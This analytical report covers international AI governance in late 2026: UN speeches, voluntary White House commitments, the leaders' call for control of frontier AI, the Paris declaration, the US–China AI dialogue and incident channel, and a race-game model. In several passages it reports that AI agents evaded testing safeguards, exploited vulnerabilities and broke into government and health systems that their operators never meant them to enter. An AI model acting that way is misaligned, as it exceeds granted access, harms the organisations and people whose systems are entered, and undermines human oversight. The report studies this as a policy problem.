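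The carefully chosen word "pacing" implies that AI might be moving too fast, but it doesn't require anyone to stop or specify who would set the speed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closer to defining it when he said that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them. A government would still need a way to tell when development had exceeded that speed.

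The same day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre notes. His administration had held this position since 2025, and the intrusion into the Commerce Department's websites evidently did not change it.

On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a meeting France had called. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Altman: "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He asked governments to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for tests of misuse and loss of control. Altman and Amodei also wanted to prevent a single company or country from holding all the power of AI.

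The four permanent members whose speeches the report covers drew different conclusions:

| Country | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | The companies' leaders are right; Britain will seek one set of global standards through the G20 |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Governments must regulate AI, as they did the atom |
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Worries about control do not justify a pause or new global governance |
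| China | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN | Countries should choose their AI freely and promote open-source models |

Kratsios had softened his language but not his policy. In 2025 he had told the Council that "so-called 'existential risks'" were an ideological fixation. Now he said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", a view he could hold while thinking the worries had some basis. He again offered American technology to allies and partners.

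Fu warned against "a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed major powers that sought "digital hegemony". China was still more open than the United States to international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing did not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. But China's enthusiasm for open-source models is hard to reconcile with strict control. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no institution can recall it or ensure that every copy keeps its safeguards.

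Many of the week's speeches about "control" were also about weapons. Guterres warned of "killer robots". Volodymyr Zelenskiy, Ukraine's president, told the General Assembly that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield. A month earlier, a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target had killed three Ukrainians. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury thought talk of killer robots obscured the more concrete question of who had authorised a machine to attack and who would answer for the result.

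Leaders who asked for human control in New York could have meant either of two problems, or both. One is a drone that selects targets because its operators want it to, which is intended behavior, however terrible the outcome. The other is an agent that does something its operators did not intend, such as breaking into a health portal on its own initiative. The leaders' agreement was therefore partly just a shared choice of words. The UN's panel and dialogue are allowed to deal only with non-military AI, so they cannot take up Zelenskiy's concern.

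### The White House commitments

On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump had lunch with about 20 technology executives and investors. The guests included Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Trump and the executives signed a set of "morally binding" commitments.

The document, as Görgen describes the excerpt that the White House released, encourages each company to do three things:

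- put internal controls in place while it trains a model;
- appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions;
- hire an outside auditor, whose reports go to an independent committee.

Zuckerberg explained that the "independent committee" was each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, mentioned "consequences" for breaking the agreement but did not name any. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory issues. He also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

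These commitments require less than the ones companies made at Seoul, because the excerpt contains no promise to stop developing a model whose risks are too high. Board oversight is also weak protection against a danger that falls mostly on outsiders, because directors answer to shareholders. The Australian patients whose health system OpenAI's agent entered, for example, have no vote in the company.

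Still, the line about "unintended intrusions" responds directly to the summer's incidents. An administration that had mocked fears of uncontrolled AI was now asking companies to assign staff to a version of that problem. Trump treated it as a matter for company management and, if necessary, the police. That approach suits a break-in that investigators can trace afterward and for which a court can award damages, but it offers little protection against a failure too large to repair.

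### What the leaders asked for

The strongest international response had come at the start of the UN week. On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre had recruited some of the other leaders himself. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered his text message in less than ten minutes with "Of course. We're in", according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Støre told the reporters that he heard the American president saying the only thing that mattered was beating China.

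The leaders begin with the benefits of AI and then warn of "serious risks to safety and security". They refer to the summer's events without naming OpenAI, describing systems that got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They say AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

They make three demands, each to a different audience. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,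 "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The shared incident reports that the leaders demanded would have helped Australia, whose government waited weeks to hear what OpenAI already knew. Their demand on companies is more confusing, because only governments can make companies test their models, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring it. Some of them already had such a law, the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models.

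The proposed institution could matter most, because no summit declaration from Bletchley to New Delhi had suggested a body to help with verification. But "enable verification" might mean sending inspectors into data centres or only publishing a manual on how to inspect them. The institution would respond to a dangerous model by holding a meeting. It would also depend on capability thresholds, which governments had failed to agree on after Seoul.

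Stubb's own statement went a little further than the text he signed. He encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have bodies able to set standards and monitor their verification, and he left out the word "explore". Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates national financial regulators but has no legal power over them. If he has that model in mind, the new institution would be much weaker than the one Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946, but more likely to be created.

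The call ranks lower on the scale for strength of wording than its title suggests. Its phrase "serious risks" is milder than the Bletchley Declaration's "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The leaders do not mention extinction, and they attribute the gravest worry, that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, to "leading scientists and executives". They partly address loss of control by describing agents that evaded safeguards and insisting on human control. They also refer to events that had already happened, whereas the Bletchley Declaration warned of risks that "may arise".

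The place of the leaders' call on the scale for strength of obligation depends on whose obligations one counts. An institution that verified limits on frontier models would belong at the top, but the leaders only asked others to explore creating one. They accepted no limit, inspection, budget or deadline themselves, so their own commitment ranks barely above naming a problem. The laboratories that inspectors would most need to visit are in the United States and China, so most signatories were proposing inspections in other countries. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to open their own facilities to inspectors.

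### Who signed the call, and who did not

Press reports disagree about the number of signatories. Aguirre gives 22 countries. The official list has 22 names, but two of them are Finnish, Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

| Region | Countries on the first list |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
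| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East, Türkiye and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

The call remained open to others, and one more country had apparently joined by the next day. A version from the Dutch government then listed leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

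The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were still missing. Nearly all the leading developers are based in these countries, which include four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia, the fifth, was not on the first list either.

Washington had ruled out anything that looked like global governance. China had complained of exclusive groups since 2023 and probably saw a text that two Nordic countries drafted outside the UN as the work of another one. France was busy with its own initiative.

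Britain's absence is stranger, because Miliband told the Security Council two days later that the companies' warnings were right. Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement on AI while Britain led the G20 in 2027. He may have thought he could mediate better if he had not signed a text that Washington disliked. The declaration from India's summit in February did not contain the word "risk", and Japan depends heavily on American protection and models. Those facts make the two countries' absence unsurprising but do not establish the reason for it.

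The list of leaders behind the effort is somewhat broader than the club of Western presidents and prime ministers that Zeff and colleagues describe. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and three Muslim-majority countries in Asia signed, and Kazakhstan signed only two months after helping to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The drafters had responded to poorer countries' main concern by promising to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI. The G77 had been asking for something similar all summer.

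The signatories had more power than they used in their text. Aguirre wanted every country to keep companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Excluding companies from markets would work in a similar way to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Losing access to a market that included Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia would be expensive for companies.

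But those countries would also lose access to any American model they barred from their markets, as foreigners did in June when the United States suspended their access to two of Anthropic's models. CFC producers needed their customers at least as much as the customers needed CFCs. With frontier AI, the customers may need the producers more, which could explain why 20 governments asked for control but did not threaten anyone with exclusion.

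### The Paris declaration of November

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway went further by signing a declaration, together with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The text is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as dangers from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". No declaration from the earlier summits contains the phrase "loss of control". The Bletchley declaration used the milder phrase "issues of control", and the ministers at Seoul described the problem without naming it.

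The text therefore reaches the third level on the scale for strength of wording, though it does so in a subordinate clause about evaluation methods. The signatories do not explain how bad a loss of control might be or whether people could recover from one.

The signatories also agreed to do more than the governments at Bletchley had. They agreed to publish the findings of their evaluations in a standard format, except for sensitive material, and to create a public repository, which could hold the results of stress tests. The American testing centre, by comparison, had stopped publishing reports on the models it examined. The signatories thought the international network of AI safety institutes, which still includes the United States, could help make results comparable.

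Their second commitment could become a serious constraint, but it can require a great deal in one country and very little in another. They promise "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. A company in France or Finland has to meet the AI Act anyway. For an American company, the latest federal standards were the "morally binding" ones that its own chief executive had signed in September.

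The companies promised shutdown mechanisms for their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They and the governments also promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI had failed to notice its agents in two American government websites. Sharing warnings might help with that, if companies report incidents they would rather not disclose. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked effective enforcement.

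The ten companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia. Several are based in countries whose governments did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, endorsed a warning about loss of control that the US administration would not sign. The first signatories did not include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Mistral's signature deserves some caution because the company had also made the Seoul commitments but still had not published a safety framework more than a year and a half later.

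France was the only one of the six governments not on the September list. The other 15 countries on that list, including Germany, did not sign on the first day, and neither did the European Commission. The declaration remained open to new endorsements, so early absences may reflect slow paperwork, but the stronger text began with less than a third of the September list's support.

### Carney's warning and the Second Committee

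Carney kept pressing the issue at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in mid-November, where he called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). Euronews summarised his concerns as economic, biological, democratic and related to human dignity. The summary omits loss of control, even though he had signed the Paris declaration nine days before the report. A prime minister speaking to governments with different worries has good reason to mention several of them, but each addition makes it harder to tell which danger the governance is meant to address.

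A week after Carney's warning, governments split in a UN vote on AI governance. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member, approved a draft resolution from Russia by 79 votes to 57. The abstentions numbered 47, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), but the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Коммерсантъ) reported 42 in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

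The draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a forum where governments can discuss civilian uses of AI for development. It also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian deputy ambassador to the UN, told reporters that its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. He accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions.

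The United States and the European Union both opposed the draft, but for different reasons. The American delegate objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches, and may have meant open-source models, which China had promoted in September. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed the substance. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed there was no consensus. Norway, Japan, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against the draft.

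Russia denied that it was duplicating existing work. Cuba supported Russia and wanted developing countries to have a real part in creating AI and writing the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second dialogue.

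The dispute was about who shapes the UN's work on AI, and about Russia, so the vote doesn't show which governments consider AI dangerous. Norway, Canada and the EU opposed the draft, although they had spent the autumn asking for stronger international oversight. North Korea, which has no record of concern about frontier models, co-sponsored it. Neither news report mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control as part of the draft.

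The vote shows how far procedural trust had fallen. In August 2025 the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue without a vote, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 to two. Nine months later, 57 members voted against a draft that expressed support for the same two bodies. The draft is only a committee's recommendation until the full General Assembly adopts it. The Assembly was due to consider it in December, and a different outcome would be surprising because the same 193 members can vote.

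### Wider agreement or louder warnings?

In early 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that a major AI security incident might change leaders' minds faster than any argument. Autumn 2026 was the first real test of that idea, and the evidence is mixed.

Ten of the 20 countries on the first list of the September call had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration as individual states: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. Four of them belong to the EU, which had endorsed it for the bloc. None of the ten had attended Bletchley, and there is little sign that they had ever disputed the danger, so their signatures reflect a new opportunity to sign rather than a change of mind.

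France is the best example of a government that changed its position. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the 2025 summit that dropped Bletchley's warning. Twenty-one months later, France hosted a declaration that named loss of control. Macron was still president, so the break-ins are the most obvious explanation for the change. He had other motives too. He had long wanted Europe to depend less on American technology, and after Washington cut off foreigners' access in June, calling for common standards was also a way to gain influence over American companies.

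The United States is the strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction. When agents from an American company entered American government websites, the government responded with voluntary commitments at home and continued to reject international rules. Australia had suffered a similar intrusion and signed the leaders' call, but it has no leading developer to protect and would gain a say in decisions it cannot influence now. A government's position in the industry seems to have mattered more than whether an agent had broken into its systems.

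China's public position at the UN hardly changed either. In September its ambassador emphasised free choice and open models, as Chinese diplomats had done all year, although Xi Jinping travelled to Washington that week to discuss AI and other issues with Trump.

The incidents led governments that were already worried to go further. Their proposals now included an institution that could help with verification, and six of them named loss of control in a joint text. These steps were larger than any the Bletchley signatories took together. But five of the six had little at stake in frontier development (Canada had a modest interest in Cohere), and a country gives up nothing by asking for limits on models it does not build.

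Burnham's plan for the G20 in 2027 will be a harder test, because the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia are all members and the group normally issues its declarations by consensus. Any one of those governments could therefore keep "loss of control" out of the text, and in the autumn of 2026 at least one clearly would have.

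## September to December 2026: what Washington and Beijing agreed

Nearly all frontier AI comes from companies in the United States and China, so a limit that either government rejected would leave much of the danger in place. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an American official said both presidents also wanted humans involved in military decisions. They announced no limit on developing frontier models.

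### From Beijing to Washington

The two leaders' first meeting of the year, in Beijing in May, was mostly about trade. They chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, says the Beijing and Washington meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, but the two governments did not set up a formal dialogue until September.

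US and Chinese trade negotiators did the preparatory work on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials discussed it during economic talks on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed. The American side proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

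Putting a finance minister in charge helped because Bessent already had a working relationship with the Chinese negotiators and could discuss AI alongside tariffs that both sides wanted to lower. But it also tied the AI talks to a trade truce that either side might break. A dispute over Taiwan had already halted the two countries' arms control talks in 2024.

### One dialogue with two names

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump held their summit on the 24th, two days after Trump had rejected international AI governance at the UN. The White House published its account late on the 25th. The Chinese government's version followed within a day and appears in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each government gave AI only a few lines:

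| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
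| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The lines are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together, but the small differences could still matter. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while Beijing agreed to create it. The wording "by November" would also have allowed a meeting in October.

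The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound "fake". The White House announced that China had accepted his term, but the Chinese government did not use it. China Central Television's Chinese-language version of the eight points uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence throughout. Two months later, Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting used a Chinese equivalent of "super intelligence", but only in summarising Trump's remarks. Xi's own remarks there were about artificial intelligence.

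Beijing may have agreed to the term in private and then ignored it, or the White House may have overstated what Beijing had accepted. Either way, the two governments could not jointly say what their dialogue was called. The American version could also mislead readers into thinking the talks were about superintelligence.

### What the two governments left out

Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. The published text also leaves out which office would answer a message and how quickly it would have to reply.

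The lines on AI do not mention catastrophe, loss of control or extinction, and they set no limit on any model. Their term, "risks", is the lowest level on the scale for strength of wording. The promise to exchange views and open a channel barely reaches the second level for obligation, which is work on a problem. The Chinese text lists AI seventh of eight points.

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous. An AI channel could help in a similar way. If an American company's agent broke into the control system of a Chinese power station, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the American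 government. A quick message explaining that nobody had ordered the intrusion, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

But the American government can only report what it knows, and that summer OpenAI had missed some of its agents' intrusions and been slow to report another. The channel will therefore depend on rules that require companies to monitor their agents and report what they find. In the United States, such monitoring and reporting were still largely voluntary.

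The White House also quickly set limits on what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He added that the United States would reject "a globalist scheme of control". China was more enthusiastic. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported its reaction on 28 September, although advancing AI is not obviously the same aim as making it safer.

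### Has the dialogue begun?

On 11 November Bessent announced that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the best evidence that the dialogue exists outside the September texts, but it is fairly weak, since officials can launch a dialogue without holding any talks.

The promised November exchange may not have been a separate meeting. When the White House published its text, The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" seemed to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments could count that hour-long meeting as the exchange, although Trump and Xi also had to cover Taiwan, Iran and farm exports. The official Chinese accounts of the meeting mention neither the dialogue nor the channel.

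According to Ng, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. By comparison, only one side had made an announcement about the AI dialogue. There is even less evidence for the incident channel, because the September texts set no date for opening it and Bessent's November announcement concerned only the dialogue.

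### Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China had used nearly the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, but Xi was now putting it to the American president as something for their two countries to do together.

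When Xi spoke of human control of AI, he probably meant, at least in part, what the scientists mean by it. Chinese officials may have censorship in mind when they talk about controlling AI, but Xi paired human control with safety risks and proposed coordinating with Washington. That proposal would make little sense if he meant only censorship.

Trump spoke against global rules the same day, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that in September Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity, while Xi took "a more measured tone".

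According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump still asked China for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The agency's shorter English version omits this request. A president can oppose rules written by 193 countries and still want a private arrangement with the one rival he takes seriously. The bilateral talks are more important than their thin results suggest because they are the only international forum on AI risk that this administration has shown much interest in creating.

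### The military understanding

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. He called this agreement one of the main achievements of the trip (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement in two ways that do not quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks out a single truck, while the second might cover only the start of a large attack and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. Armed forces buying autonomous drones could accept the second version much more easily.

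China's published accounts of the meeting do not confirm either version. Xinhua's English report and its longer Chinese one both include Xi's general appeal for human control, and neither mentions military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi may have discussed the matter privately and left it out of the record, or Chinese officials may have preferred not to publicise a promise that could restrict their armed forces. Alternatively, Bessent may have applied Xi's broad statement about human control to the military himself. He told CNBC that competition was irrelevant "when it says that both sides agree", which sounds as if he had a document in mind, but he may have been speaking loosely, and no text has come to light. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted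 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Until China confirms it, the understanding is one official's account of a conversation. It would be valuable if real, because it goes beyond nuclear weapons to conventional forces, where an AI system that misread a radar signal could start a war before anyone checked. But it would not address the problem of a civilian model that escapes its developer's control.

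In September, the American and Chinese armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and both countries published or reported this. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but officers who can reach each other during a crisis could also ask whether a machine had caused it.

### Chips, cyberattacks and the race

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had concentrated on chips shipped to China, so Chinese companies could get round them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule requires licences for chips in those data centres if the centres supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026)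 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

The rule could hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot, a leading one, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and guessed that the companies were "probably many years behind".

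He also alleged that Chinese models had played a part in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence against these "dangerous" models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This argument can justify almost any pace of development, because evidence that a foreign model is dangerous becomes a reason to speed up. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning about the American agents that broke into government websites.

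According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, and has resisted calls to slow down because that would help China catch up. Xi said nothing comparable in his published remarks in Shenzhen, where he talked about managing differences and a "giant ship" that the two leaders were steering together. But China has had a plan since 2017 to lead the world in AI, and because it is behind, it has good reason to sound cooperative while it catches up.

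### Why incidents were easier than limits

Trump and Xi could agree on an incident channel because it does not affect who wins the race. Each government benefits from learning about a runaway agent, whether its own companies are ahead or behind. A limit on training would directly affect the race, and so it matters far more what happens if one side cheats:

| Agreement | Cost of keeping it | If the other side cheats |
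|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Admitting embarrassing failures | The honest side has revealed more than it learned |
| Human involvement in major military action | Slower decisions in some battles | The other side may react faster in a war |
| A limit on frontier training | Giving up profits and new abilities | The other side may gain a lasting lead |

The military understanding that Bessent announced is harder to verify than an agreement on large training runs would be. China has no way to see whether an American commander really considered a computer's recommendation or just pressed a button. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could at least look for. The governments probably chose the military subject anyway because keeping the agreement requires little change, since presidents and generals already want to decide for themselves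 when to start a war.

Deciding where to set a limit is a separate difficulty. If both countries froze their most capable models at today's level, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States. The Soviet Union rejected a similar bargain, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. If they set the limit above any existing model, Chinese developers could catch up before it applied to anyone, and Trump has said he doesn't want that. A limit looks fair to both sides only if they are about equal, or if both are so afraid of the next generation of models that they care less about who is ahead.

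Washington has another reason not to bargain. Its chip controls already slow down Chinese developers without slowing down American ones, so under a mutual limit it would have to restrict its own developers in return for a Chinese slowdown that it already partly has. If Chinese chips improve faster than Bessent expects, the controls will become much less effective, and the United States might then find a mutual limit more attractive, but China might by then have less reason to accept one.

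The chip rule could also help verify a limit on training. To enforce the rule, officials will need to know who rents large amounts of computing power and from which data centres. Inspectors would want much the same information. But the American government is now collecting it to hold China back, which will do little to encourage Beijing to volunteer more.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists should be another easy subject for agreement, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested after the Paris summit, because neither government wants a gang to shut down its hospitals. The September texts do not mention such misuse of AI, although an attack of this kind would presumably count as an incident. The two countries already cooperate against criminals. Their police forces jointly solved several drug cases in 2026 and caught dozens of suspects, according to the Chinese text, and Xi also praised joint work against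 telephone and online fraud. The two governments could add AI-assisted fraud to that work without agreeing about extinction or about the word for AI.

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that the leaders might want to start with something relatively easy and build trust from there. He meant soybeans and other farm goods, as opposed to AI and chips. Within AI, the same logic favours starting with incidents rather than limits.

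### A real start or a cheap gesture

The best reason to take the September agreement seriously is that the Trump administration was willing to make it. In February the administration had voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, but seven months later it agreed with China, its main rival, to discuss AI's "risks and benefits". The two governments had held talks devoted to AI only once before, in Geneva in 2024, and those ended without a joint statement or a second round. This time both governments published nearly identical wording and promised another exchange.

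Standing arrangements can also outlast a friendly meeting, because officials who know each other can keep talking when their leaders are not on speaking terms. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a personal relationship is a poor basis for managing a danger that may last for decades. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis in the September results on lower-level officials, military talks and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

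The Cold War offers some support for this view. The Americans and Soviets agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on the partial test ban less than two months later. But the first agreement may not have led to the second, since both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders. Kennedy and Khrushchev also shared a view of the danger of nuclear war, while Trump and Xi, judging by their public statements, do not share a view of the danger of AI.

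A sceptic can point out that neither side gave up much. Neither government promised to change any company's behaviour, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs, and the Chinese statement was one page long and short on detail, as ABC News reported. The announcement alone let Trump tell worried voters that he was talking to China about AI, and let Xi present himself as the responsible leader of a great power, whether or not anyone ever used the channel.

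The sceptic is right that the agreement has so far required little of either government, but it could still be useful. The two governments have not yet shown that it works. It would be much more convincing if they published a definition of an incident and named the offices responsible. The real test would come when one of them had to report something embarrassing, such as an AI agent from its own leading company inside the other's military network. Reporting that promptly would show that the government was keeping the agreement even at the risk of giving its rival a grievance and some technical secrets.

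### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the leaders must decide what happens to the trade truce, which they extended in September until 10 January 2027.

The prospects for AI are poorer. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. As host, the United States has considerable influence over the agenda. The two leaders could still settle how the incident channel will work, or put the military understanding in writing, at their own meeting. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and AI would fit naturally into it. But the truce runs out less than a month after the summit, so tariffs will probably take up most of their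 time.

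## Does the existential framing help or hinder agreement?

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to discuss the "risks and benefits" of AI, but neither government called any of the risks existential. Some researchers think rivals could agree on much more if they did see AI as an existential risk. An AI system that escaped human control could kill Americans and Chinese alike, so each country has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. Critics reply that talk of extinction distracts governments, helps the companies that are already ahead, or makes AI look so powerful that every government wants to have it first.

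### A race between two states

A simple game shows how far a common danger can take two rivals. Each state decides whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The table gives what a state gets if nothing goes wrong, in invented units:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 6 | 0 |
| This state races | 10 | 5 |

If either state races, there is also a probability p that people lose control of AI. Both states then get −100, whoever was winning.

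A state that expects its rival to pause can expect a payoff of 6 if it pauses too. If it races, it gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, which averages 10 − 110p. Pausing is better when 6 > 10 − 110p, which means p is more than 4/110, or about 3.6%.

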